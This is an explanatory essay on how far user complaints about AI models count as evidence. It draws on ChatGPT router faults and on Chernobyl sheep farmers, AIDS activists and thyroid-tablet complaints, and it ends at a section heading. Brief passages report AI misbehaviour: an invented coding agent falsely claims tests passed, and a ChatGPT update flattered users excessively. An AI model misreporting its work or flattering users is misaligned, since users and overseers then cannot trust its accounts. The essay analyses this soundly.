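# User reports as evidence about AI model behaviour

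## Who heavy users are and why they see what tests miss

A user report is a user's account of how an AI model behaved. Users might report that its answers have got worse, that it misled them, or that it has picked up a strange habit. They post these reports on forums and social media, or send them to the developer through a feedback button. Developers, safety researchers and regulators then have to decide how much weight to give them. This is difficult because users often notice a change before the developer does, but often misjudge its cause.

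OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, soon complained about it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on X and Reddit that the company was dealing with the complaints, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" had failed for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. The autoswitcher was part of a router, software that sent each prompt to one of four versions of GPT-5, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* describes. The users had noticed a real fault, but little on their screens could have shown them that it was in the router. Altman promised in the same statement to make it clearer which model was answering.

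In November 2026, Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, asked readers of the technology site Android Authority whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. More than 1,200 voted, and over 60% said it had. They may be right, but they chose to answer, and a vote includes no example, date or setting that anyone could check. What would turn a complaint like theirs into a finding like the one about the autoswitcher, and how much weight does it deserve in the meantime?

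### Heavy users and other observers

Heavy users rely on a model for much of their working or daily life, so they have a detailed sense of its normal behaviour. A programmer who uses a coding model all day is the obvious example, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for months may know its manner just as well. A casual user, who asks a few questions a week, can see that an answer is odd but has little to compare it with.

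Paid testers may spend as many hours with a model as heavy users do, but on tasks that someone else chose. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) points out that crowdworkers do structured tasks outside their ordinary use of technology. Outside researchers start from a hypothesis and build a test for it. They usually keep far better records than heavy users do, but they look mainly at the behaviour the hypothesis concerns. These groups overlap, since an engineer at an AI company may be both a heavy user and a tester.

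No survey seems to count heavy users in this sense. The nearest measure is how often people use AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about a quarter used chatbots daily. About 8% used them about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily at work as of August 2026. The share was 44% in technology and 29% in finance.

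About four in ten adults in the Pew survey used chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. One in ten used them for emotional support. Worldwide, more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses.

Heavy users differ from occasional users in how they use AI as well as how often. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. (An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a file editor or a web browser.) They found that heavy users "look qualitatively different from occasional users", running longer and harder tasks, and several agents at once. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. An employee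 at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only because the agents work in parallel. Johnston and colleagues stress that OpenAI's staff are not typical, but use also varies widely among customers. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the top tenth of firms by AI use generate 8.3 times as much model output per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

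### What sits behind the name of a model

What users call "the model" is several things stacked together, and the developer can change any of them without telling anyone.

The model itself, the trained network that produces text, is at the bottom. Developers sometimes replace it without changing its name. In February 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast variant. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), outside programmers reached it through a label ending in "latest". A program that used this label would have received the new version without any change to its code.

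The harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. It determines which files a coding model can open, which commands it can run and how much of a long conversation still reaches it. The same model can therefore behave very differently in two harnesses.

The instructions include the system prompt, which is text the developer places before the user's messages. Changing a few lines of it can alter a model's manner overnight. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025 to curb excessive flattery, and did not begin restoring the previous model until Monday. It had not announced the faulty model update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

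Finally, a model's behaviour can depend on the chips it runs on. Anthropic serves its model Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own tuning. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a wrong setting on the Google chips in August 2025 that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, even though the model itself had not changed.

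Several parts of an AI service can change at once. OpenAI released the GPT-5.2 Instant update on 10 February 2026. That morning, one group of GPT-5.2 servers ran short of capacity, and conversations failed for paying users for about 105 minutes, according to OpenAI's status page (OpenAI, 2026). Someone who posted that evening that GPT-5.2 "had changed" could have been describing the updated model, the overloaded servers or both.

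### How developers test before release

Developers mainly test models with evaluations, which are repeatable tests of a model's ability or conduct, scored by a fixed rule. A simple example is a set of mathematics problems with known answers. By OpenAI's account, its routine in 2025 began with evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked with each new model to judge how it felt to use, which they called "vibe checks". The most capable models and risky new products also went through red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company acted as attackers and tried to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. The last step was a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. It measured these reactions through thumbs up or down, choices between two answers shown side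 by side, and patterns of use.

Even this much testing leaves gaps that heavy users happen to fill, because an evaluation covers only what its writer thought to ask. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, which found that users correct agents frequently and that real use often differs from benchmark-style tests. Evaluations can also be run incorrectly. In September 2026, OpenAI revised published scores for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

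The safety tests that could block a launch in 2025 dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception, but used the results mainly to track progress. It committed to treating deception as a possible reason to hold a model back only after the flattery episode. An A/B test has the volume that evaluations lack, but it measures whether people liked an answer, and someone the model has misled may well click thumbs up. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it find the subtler problems.

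### Regressions, deceptions and quirks

Reports from users fall into three kinds, and each calls for a different check.

A regression is a drop in quality compared with an earlier state of the same product. A coding model that fails this week at tasks it managed last week is a clear case. The complaints about GPT-5 on its first day are a borderline case, because the product had almost no earlier state. Someone has to compare the earlier and later states to confirm a regression.

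Deception is any output or action by a model that misleads its user, whatever the cause inside the model. A coding agent that says all tests passed when it never ran them has deceived its user, even if its memory was confused. A user can check for deception by comparing the model's account with the transcript, which records what the user and model wrote and what the model did. Scheming is a much stronger charge, because it means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the user or developer, and evidence of deception is not enough to show it.

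A quirk is a recurring oddity of tone, wording or habit that nobody intended. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. The complaint was about tone, but a safety researcher had come across the word "goblin" a few times and asked for it to be included in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. A single odd word isn't evidence of a quirk, so quirks have to be counted across many conversations.

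### Why heavy users notice

The most obvious advantage heavy users have is that they send more requests. Suppose a fault affects 1 request in 1,000. The chance that it affects none of *n* requests is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of encountering it at least once is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Who sends the requests | Requests | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation with 500 prompts | 500 | 0.5 | 39% |
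| Casual user, 5 a day for 30 days | 150 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Heavy user, 200 a day for 30 days | 6,000 | 6 | 99.8% |

A 500-prompt evaluation will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, while a heavy user who sends about 6,000 prompts a month should meet it about six times. A developer would need roughly 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Seeing it once may not help much, because one extra failure in 500 prompts lowers a score by 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would comment on.

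The percentages assume that each request runs the same risk, whatever happened to earlier ones. (The average of six only requires the overall rate to be right for that user's requests.) Real faults often break this assumption. In August 2025 Anthropic's system sent 0.8% of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some users meet a fault like this repeatedly while others never do, so a user who reports that the model is broken and one who finds it normal can both be accurate.

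Heavy users also learn less about a model if they don't read its output. The employee with 71 agent-hours a day cannot watch most of it, and may know the model's work less closely than someone who reads every line of a single session.

Long sessions and unusual settings also matter because some faults cannot appear in an ordinary test. One bug behind the 2026 complaints about Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, so no number of fresh prompts would have triggered it. Users also use models in ways that no test-writer listed. More than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), and six months after signing up, people have doubled the number of distinct tasks they have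 tried.

Heavy users also have a personal baseline. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, one user reported that the model's thinking time on similar tasks had fallen from 30 minutes to between 10 and 15. A newcomer would have found nothing strange in a ten-minute wait. The user suggested that either OpenAI had made the model faster or the model was reasoning less, but no one could tell which from the timings alone.

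Heavy users also have a stake in the result. A programmer whose release depends on the code will run it and find out that it fails, whereas a tester who has marked an answer as plausible moves on to the next. But having a stake also makes users suspicious. The same forum user wondered whether OpenAI was limiting the model's use of tools to push customers towards Codex, a guess about motive that timing the model could not support.

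## Two cases in which lay experience corrected experts

People noticed real faults and misjudged their causes long before there were AI models. Researchers in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, trust and dispute scientific and technical knowledge, have often examined disputes between experts and people who know a subject from daily life. They use the term "lay expertise" for the relevant knowledge that people without formal credentials in a field have, usually from experience. Two of the best-known cases concern sheep farmers in northern England after the Chernobyl accident and AIDS activists in the United States. Each group corrected experts on some points and was wrong or later changed its mind on others.

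### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto upland Britain. The government first said there was no risk to health, but on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the open hills of the Lake District, where the limit was 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks. Restrictions in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought the total to almost 9,800 farms and 4.3 million sheep. That was about a fifth of all the sheep in the UK, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026).

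The three-week forecast was based on a sensible calculation. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the concentration in their bodies halves about every 12 days. A lamb that started at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram and ate no more caesium would fall below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 after three weeks.

But the lambs did eat more caesium. The scientists' model came from observations of alkaline clay soils. Rain washes caesium off the grass into the clay, which binds it chemically so that plants cannot take it up, and the lambs are contaminated only once. The fells have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile, so roots draw it back into the grass and the lambs eat it again. The sociologist Brian Wynne explains in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that scientists had studied peaty soils before, but only for physical properties such as erosion. They had unknowingly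 applied a result from clay soils to peaty ones, and the mistake became clear only over the next two years.

A three-week ban would have cost the hill farmers little, since few of their lambs were ready to sell before late August. But on 24 July the ministry made the ban indefinite, which threatened to ruin them, because hill farms have very little valley grass and farmers must sell most of their lambs before it runs out. From August the government let them sell contaminated lambs marked with paint. Buyers could move these lambs but not slaughter them until their contamination had dropped. The price of marked sheep collapsed, and many lowland farmers bought them cheaply and resold them at a large profit once they were clean.

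Scientists meanwhile advised the hill farmers to wait, because they still expected the contamination to fall soon. Farmers who took this advice faced costly disruption to their farming year, and lost compensation because they missed the prescribed period for selling. Officials also suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner valley pastures for longer. One farmer told Wynne that this would have reduced the valley to a desert in days, and others pointed out that it would also damage the next year's lamb crop. Another farmer, who had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw, recalled an official mentioning it as a possible feed.

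The clearest clash was over a field trial to find out whether bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, would stop sheep from recontaminating themselves. Following a standard design, scientists spread bentonite at different concentrations on separate plots, fenced sheep into each plot, and compared them at intervals with sheep on untreated ground. The farmers objected that their sheep were used to roaming over open fell and would lose condition if penned in, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead anyway, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

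### The dispute over Sellafield

The part of Cumbria that stayed contaminated was a crescent of hills close to Sellafield, a nuclear site on the coast. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale, a reactor there caught fire and spread radioactive material over much the same area. Many farmers suspected that at least some of the caesium on their land had come from Sellafield.

Government scientists could test this by measuring the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which gives a rough age for the material because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. At public meetings the scientists said unequivocally that the caesium on the fells had the Chernobyl signature. It later emerged that only about half of it came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons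 tests and the 1957 fire.

One farmer had noticed that steam from the cooling towers hit the fells just where the contamination was worst. Wynne calls the suggested link apparently unfounded but not unreasonable, because scientists knew that low cloud and mist could leave radioactive material directly on hillsides. When interviewers asked farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many talked about the secrecy after the 1957 fire. The interviewers first thought these farmers were dodging the question, then realised that this was their answer. The authorities had misled them before, so the farmers saw no reason to believe them now. This was a reasonable ground for distrust, but it was not evidence of where the caesium came from.

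Seeing how the measurements were made also made the farmers trust official certainty less. One described a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, but only three failed when the operator tested them again. The operator had to hold the counter against each sheep's backside, which was difficult because sheep jump about.

| What farmers said | How it turned out |
|---|---|
| Penned sheep would lose condition and ruin the bentonite trial | Right. Scientists abandoned it for this reason |
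| Valley grass could not support lambs held back from sale | Right. Overgrazing led the government to allow the sale of marked lambs |
| Officials were too sure of their forecasts | Right. The restrictions lasted 26 years in the worst-affected areas |
| Some of the caesium was there before Chernobyl | Right |
| None of it came from Chernobyl | Wrong. About half did |
| Officials knew about earlier contamination and hid it | Not shown |

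The farmers were most reliable about sheep and grass, which they handled every day. None of the farmers Wynne quotes predicted that peat would keep returning caesium to the grass. They were right to suspect older contamination, and they asked for the right evidence, measurements taken on the fell tops before 1986. The ministry sent them a document with only later data, and then figures for the lowland coast. The farmers concluded that the ministry was either hiding the measurements or had never taken any. Nisbet writes that nobody had taken any in the nearby uplands, which suggests neglect more than concealment. But some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government at the time.

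Wynne reports what "many" or "most" farmers thought without counting them, and did not set out to score their claims. The study therefore shows that farmers were right on several points that mattered, but not how often they were right. Nisbet relies on Wynne's interviews for the farmers' early experience, so the two accounts are not independent.

Officials could also have misread the farmers' silence. Many had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and these farmers refused to voice their doubts to journalists. An ordinary attitude survey might have recorded them as "don't knows".

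### How farmers and scientists came to cooperate

Under the Mark and Release scheme for marked sheep, monitoring teams measured live animals on the farms. Farmers helped them and discussed what the readings meant, and Nisbet credits this with restoring some of the farmers' dignity. The scheme also protected their market. Inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses in 1989 and found none above the limit.

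The farmers never trusted central government again, but they came to trust scientists from the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, who lived locally, sometimes stayed on a farm for several days, and were open about what they did not know. This openness made the scientists more credible, although officials had assumed that laypeople could not handle uncertainty.

By August 1990 about 90% of the restricted farms in England and Wales were free of controls, but hardly any more followed in the next ten years. In 1997 scientists from the National Radiological Protection Board consulted farmers, landowners and conservation bodies about alternatives to the testing, including clean feed, improved pasture and a slow-release dose of Prussian Blue, a pigment that reduces how much caesium a sheep absorbs. Mark and Release continued after farmers or other groups rejected many of the options because they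 would have harmed protected land, hurt the image of upland lamb as an organic product, or cost too much for what they achieved.

A new way of measuring the risk finally ended the controls. Under the old limit, all lamb above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram counted as unsafe, however much anyone ate. The Food Standards Agency, which had taken over responsibility for food safety, instead estimated the radiation dose that the most exposed consumers would get if the controls ended. The estimate was at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, below the reference level of 1. After a public consultation that drew 15 responses, the agency removed the last restrictions on 1 June 2012. Nisbet, who co-wrote the report on the 1997 consultation, rightly describes this as successful cooperation, but the cooperation had mostly worked in favour of keeping the testing, and even in 2012 a few Welsh farmers worried that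 ending it would damage their lamb's reputation.

### AIDS activists and the demand for clean data

The American activists were more successful at changing what experts did. In the mid-1980s they directed most of their anger at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale. They demanded faster approval of experimental treatments and set up "buyers clubs" to import unproven drugs, though it was unclear whether this was legal. The FDA approved AZT, a drug against HIV, in early 1987. By the late 1980s activists had realised that faster approval was little use if there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials.

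Most of these were randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients at random to the treatment or to a comparison group. They wanted participants who were as alike as possible and took no other medicines, because differences between patients can obscure a drug's effect. A trial was often the patients' only way to get a drug that might save them.

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how trial rules affected Terry Sutton, an activist who was at risk of going blind from an infection. Sutton wanted to join a trial of a drug for the infection, but the rules excluded anyone who had already taken a different drug. Sutton's roommate had decided to put off all treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton told a newspaper in 1989, shortly before dying.

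Activists argued that such rules were bad for the science as well as for the patients. Some trials could not recruit enough people because their terms were so unattractive. In others, patients lied to get in or secretly took other medicines, so the data looked clean when it was not. The trials' designers were badly placed to know this because the patients were hiding it from them. Epstein gives no figures for how common the cheating was, so its effect on results remains uncertain.

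### How the activists became credible

The most important of the four tactics Epstein identifies was learning the language of medicine. ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, was the best-known protest group. Mark Harrington, a former film student who became one of its leaders in New York, stayed up one night listing the words an activist would have to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, an activist in San Francisco, took home a stack of papers about a foot high and understood none of it until about the tenth reading. Lein would arrive at meetings with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, and researchers expected very little, but they often changed their minds once Lein began to talk about the science.

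Activists also claimed to speak for people with AIDS. This gave them leverage, because researchers needed patients who would join their trials and follow the rules. It is harder to say whether the activists really did represent people with AIDS. One said in retrospect that she had represented activists, who were only some of the people with AIDS.

The activists combined moral arguments with scientific ones. Early trials had enrolled mostly middle-class white men. The activists said this was unfair to everyone else who wanted access to new drugs, and that the results might not apply to women, drug users or people with haemophilia. Defenders of the old rules had to answer both objections.

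Finally, the activists took sides in an existing argument among doctors. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a specialist in clinical trials at Yale, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients to get a clean answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which include the messy variety that doctors see in practice. John James, a former computer programmer who edited *AIDS Treatment News*, introduced activists to the distinction. They could then argue for pragmatic trials with some doctors on their side.

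Street protests supported all of this. Demonstrations at the FDA in 1988 and the NIH in 1990 each drew more than 1,000 people. Protests could also be technical. In *Impure Science*, Epstein (1996) describes activists outside Harvard Medical School who poured fake blood on the pavement and handed students a mock course outline. One of its topics was whether the pursuit of "elegant science" was destroying the activists' community.

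### What the activists won and what it cost

Researchers began to admit a wider range of patients to trials and to let them take other medicines at the same time. Activists gained votes on the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug trials, and seats on FDA advisory committees and hospital review boards. They helped decide which studies received money and helped change the definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women with HIV.

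They had advantages that most patients lack. Their leaders were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and gay communities already had political organisations, money, and members who were doctors or scientists. In *AIDS and Objectivity* (1997), a review of *Impure Science*, Feldman complains that the book sometimes refers to "AIDS activists" as a unified group when it is about gay activists from particular organisations. The book also says almost nothing about other countries. The case shows what a well-equipped group of patients could do, but is weaker evidence about patients in general.

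The leaders' new knowledge also divided the movement. Epstein cites a study of ACT UP in New York that describes a gap between "lay expert" activists, who could talk to researchers, and "lay lay" activists, who could not. Some members resented the access that white men had to officials, or feared that the leaders were adopting the researchers' outlook. These tensions contributed to formal splits in several cities. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted the activists who worked with them, but these activists had come to trust controlled experiments more.

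Part of the reason was disappointment with the drugs. Activists had pressed for early approval when waiting seemed the greater danger. By the mid-1990s the benefits of the existing antiviral drugs were in dispute, and patients who got a drug sooner still needed to know whether it worked. Some leading activists, particularly on the East Coast, moved back towards the strict trials they had once attacked, because they wanted firm data. Others accused them of conservatism.

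The activists had identified a real conflict between the trial rules and the way desperate patients behave. But Epstein set out to explain how the activists became credible, and does not test whether the reformed trials gave more accurate answers than the old ones would have.

### Who counts as an expert

Cases like these led many STS researchers to argue for giving the public a larger role in technical decisions. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) thought that this argument set no limit on who should count as an expert, if people without credentials can know things that scientists don't.

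They begin their answer by rejecting the phrase "lay expertise", because a layperson is by definition not an expert. In their view, the Cumbrian farmers were a small group of specialists who happened to have no certificates. Experience alone does not make someone an expert either. A person may have spent years lying in bed in the morning, but anyone else could do it just as well without practice.

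Collins and Evans then distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough knowledge to contribute to a field's work. Interactional expertise is enough knowledge to have a worthwhile conversation with the people who do that work, whether or not one could do it oneself. They drew the distinction from their own work as sociologists. A sociologist who studies physicists has to learn to talk physics with them but very rarely contributes to physics.

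On this account, the farmers had contributory expertise in sheep and fells but could not speak the language of radiation science. The ministry's scientists could have solved the problem by learning to talk to the farmers, since only one side needs to understand the other. Failing that, a go-between could have translated. Collins and Evans suggest that the AIDS activists had no go-between and joined the discussion only after learning the scientists' language themselves.

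Collins and Evans also distinguish knowing about an issue from having a right to a say in it. If London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers, they would have had an owner's right to influence what happened to the sheep. The farmers would still have been the ones who knew about the sheep.

On this theory, the public should sometimes be less involved. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, and television viewers saw the flask survive. The crash was weaker proof of the flasks' safety than it looked, because the organisers had taken the wheels off the wagon that carried the flask, and there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse, and a rail could have pierced the flask. Few viewers could have known that these details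 mattered.

One objection is that nobody can tell who the real experts were until a dispute is over. Collins and Evans reply that governments cannot wait that long, so they have to judge people's expertise in advance and may as well do it carefully. I think the bentonite trial supports them, because the scientists could have recognised before running it that the farmers knew about penned sheep.

It is harder to decide which fields count at all. Astrologers have skills that take years to learn, but Collins and Evans would still keep them out of technical decisions. They argue that the farmers' knowledge was continuous with that of radiation ecologists in a way that astrology is not, but admit they cannot fully justify drawing the line there.

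In his reply, *Seasick on the Third Wave* (2003), Wynne objected that they had reduced public disputes to disagreements about facts. People often reject an expert's answer because they think it answers the wrong question. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), Jasanoff argued that expertise depends on institutions as well as personal skill, because institutions help decide whose skill counts and for what. Citizens also take part in technical decisions to hold experts to account and to challenge how officials frame a problem, neither of which requires special knowledge.

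The end of the sheep restrictions gives these objections some support. For over 20 years, officials asked whether a lamb exceeded 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. The controls ended after the Food Standards Agency asked how much radiation consumers would actually receive, and whether the disruption to farmers was proportionate to it. Answering the old question more skilfully would not have led to this change.

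Collins and Evans can accept much of this. In their 2002 paper, they leave citizens' political rights in place and concede that scientists may not have been asked the questions the public cares about. *The politics and policy of the Third Wave* (Collins, Weinel and Evans, 2010) sets out the political side of the theory at more length. Collins has also pointed to the danger of leaving every doubt open. In an essay excerpted on the website AIDSTruth, he discusses former South African president Thabo Mbeki's claim that nobody had proved that antiretroviral drugs reduce mother-to-child transmission of HIV. Collins says Mbeki was right in logic but wrong for all practical purposes. Still, somebody has to decide which part of a dispute is technical, and Jasanoff's objection applies to that decision too.

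Prior (2003), in *Belief, knowledge and expertise*, raised a different doubt, that patients' experience is limited and idiosyncratic. Prior does not dispute that patients know their own lives and circumstances in detail. But they learn about only one case from their experience, which is rarely enough to explain what causes a disease or how best to manage it.

One reply is that patients' knowledge can be combined with that of professionals. *Experience as Evidence*, a study of patient involvement in health services, treats the two kinds of knowledge as mixing and changing when patients and professionals work together. But it also found that professionals tended to detach patients' experiences from their lives and use them for their own purposes. A second reply is that some lay knowledge covers more than a single case. Hill farmers inherited theirs from earlier generations, and activists compared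 the experiences of many patients. Prior's argument remains strong against one person's account of a cause, which many complaints about AI models contain.

### When lay knowledge was right and when it was heard

The farmers and activists were most reliable about things they dealt with directly and could see the results of. Farmers knew what happened to fenced sheep, and patients knew whether they had hidden a medicine from a researcher. Many people had also seen the same thing and could compare notes, which helped. They were less reliable about matters that nobody can observe without instruments or records, such as the origin of a caesium atom, the motives of a ministry or the effect of a drug on survival. Even then, experience could raise a suspicion worth testing, as it did with the older caesium. A heavy user of an AI model is in a similar position, because they see its answers directly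 but can observe almost nothing about the servers it runs on.

The activists got a hearing because they could use the researchers' technical language, had allies in the profession, and could make it hard to recruit patients for a trial. The farmers had none of these advantages in 1986. The ministry did not need their agreement to impose a ban, and their knowledge was not written down in any form that its scientists recognised. Later, scientists who lived nearby gave them a better hearing and went through the readings with them.

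As a result, scientists ignored what the farmers correctly told them about the penned sheep, while activists won influence over drug policy before anyone knew how well the drugs worked. Activists could also become fluent before they were accurate. Douglas Richman, a virologist on the NIH trials network, told Epstein that Harrington's first talk to the researchers was so inaccurate that a medical student would have been punished for it. Harrington already had access to the researchers by then, and he later became what Richman called a sophisticated and important contributor.

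## What a user's report can establish and what it cannot

A complaint about an AI model usually contains four claims: what happened, under what circumstances, why it happened and how much it matters. The person who wrote it may be the best witness to one and have no way of knowing another. Similarly, the Cumbrian farmers were right about penned sheep but wrong to rule out caesium from Chernobyl. Anyone who handles reports therefore has to judge the claims separately, and shouldn't reject a good description of an event because it comes with an implausible explanation.

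### One report, line by line

Suppose a programmer who works with a coding agent all day posts this (invented) report:

> The agent has been useless since Tuesday. Yesterday I asked it to fix a rounding bug in our invoices, and it said all the tests had passed. It never ran them. I used the same prompt and settings as last week. They've obviously swapped in a cheaper model to save money. We sent 40 customers the wrong bill, and nobody should trust this thing with real work.

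| Line | Kind of claim | What the programmer can know | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless since Tuesday | What happened, compared with before | That recent work went badly | Similar tasks from before and after Tuesday |
| It said all the tests had passed | What happened | The exact words | The transcript |
| It never ran them | What happened | Only what the screen showed | The commands in the transcript |
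| Same prompt and settings | Circumstances | The visible settings and the words typed | The saved prompt, and the developer's list of changes |
| They swapped in a cheaper model to save money | Cause | Almost nothing | The developer's release records |
| 40 customers got the wrong bill | Importance | The whole loss | The invoices |
| Nobody should trust it | Importance | Nothing about other users | The failure rate across many users |

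The line about what the agent said is the strongest evidence, because it concerns a single event that left a record. The programmer may have inferred "It never ran them" from the wrong bills, though it is worded just as plainly. If the agent did run the tests and they missed the rounding bug, its statement was true.

The programmer knows only some of the circumstances. Even if the prompt is the same, the system prompt, server or conversation length may differ. The programmer's explanation of the cause combines several guesses, and something may well have changed on Tuesday even if the model did not and nobody was trying to save money. The programmer knows best what 40 wrong bills cost the business, but the advice to everyone else depends on how often the agent does this, which one person's experience can't show.

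### Thyroid tablets in New Zealand

Distinguishing an event from its cause is harder when thousands of people report the same thing. Two surges of complaints about thyroid tablets show why.

People with an underactive thyroid take a daily tablet of thyroxine, the hormone they lack. The right dose range is narrow and differs between patients, so doctors adjust the dose with blood tests. About 70,000 New Zealanders took these tablets, and from 1973 the government paid for only one brand, Eltroxin. In 2007 its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, moved production from Canada to Germany. The hormone stayed the same, but the inactive ingredients and the tablet's colour, size and taste changed. New Zealand had received 14 reports of side effects from the tablets in 30 years. It then received more than 1,400 in 18 months, according to *The Nocebo Effect*, a review of how negative expectations can produce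 symptoms.

*Thyroxine* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) attributes most of the surge to publicity and distrust. Tests for the medicines regulator, Medsafe, had found the right amount of hormone in the new tablets. Of the first 294 reports, 251 arrived after the story reached the press. The Auckland region, where the media gave the story little coverage, had 31% of the population and 16% of the reports. Three regions with heavy coverage had 22% of the population and 41% of the reports. Monthly reports peaked at 492 in September 2008 and fell to 21 in November, after officials announced they were approving another brand.

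On this account, the patients' symptoms were real. Even on treatment, thyroid patients have more physical symptoms and distress than other people, so someone who has just heard that the tablets are bad will often have a symptom to blame on them.

The regional pattern is good evidence that publicity drove the reports, but publicity can also prompt people with a real problem to report it. Faasse and colleagues accepted that the new tablets might have had a stronger or weaker effect in up to 5% of patients, but thought this could explain only a small part of the surge. Yet 5% of 70,000 is 3,500 people, more than twice the number of reports. Such a change would not explain the itching and eye pain that many patients described, which are not thyroid symptoms, but it could explain more of the reports than the article suggests.

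Replies to *Thyroxine* on the journal's website made this point. The pharmacist the article had called the patients' champion wrote that the equivalence study had used European-made Eltroxin for comparison, while New Zealanders had been taking the Canadian version. Roger Weeks, who chaired a charity that collects data from doctors' records, noted that the manufacturer's study had 35 healthy volunteers and was not designed to compare side effects. He wanted regulators to search anonymised medical records instead.

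### A larger surge in France

French researchers did search such records after a similar change. In March 2017, Merck replaced the formula of its thyroxine tablet, Levothyrox, with a more stable one that the authorities had asked for. Again, only the inactive ingredients changed. According to Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019), *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations*, about 2.19 million patients had to switch, and 31,411 of them (1.43%) reported side effects within 13 months.

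In July 2018 the French medicines regulator described the new formula's side effects as similar in kind to those of the old one but "totally unexpected" in frequency (ANSM, 2018). It did not attribute them to patients' expectations, and said the reports gave it no basis for a hypothesis about the cause. Among 1,745 patients with thyroid test results, 23% had too little thyroid activity and 10% too much. To tell whether the new formula had affected this third of patients, we would need to know how many patients are outside the normal range in an ordinary year.

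The records study compared patients who received the old formula in spring 2016 with patients who received the new one in spring 2017, just over 2 million people in total, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. EPI-PHARE's *Consequences of switching to the new Levothyrox formula in France* (2019) found no increase in deaths, hospital stays, sick leave of a week or more, or the use of drugs for the symptoms patients had reported. Patients did see doctors more often, and ANSM estimated 360,000 extra consultations, a rise of 2%, mostly between August and October 2017. Most patients had switched months earlier, but thyroid hormone acts slowly and publicity takes time to build, so the delay is consistent with either the new formula or the publicity causing the extra consultations.

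The regulator concluded that the new formula was not toxic in itself and that the results reflected the difficulties some patients had in switching to it. Coucke-Haddad (2025) reports in *Lévothyrox* that the old formula will stay on sale in France until the end of 2028.

### How an average can hide individuals

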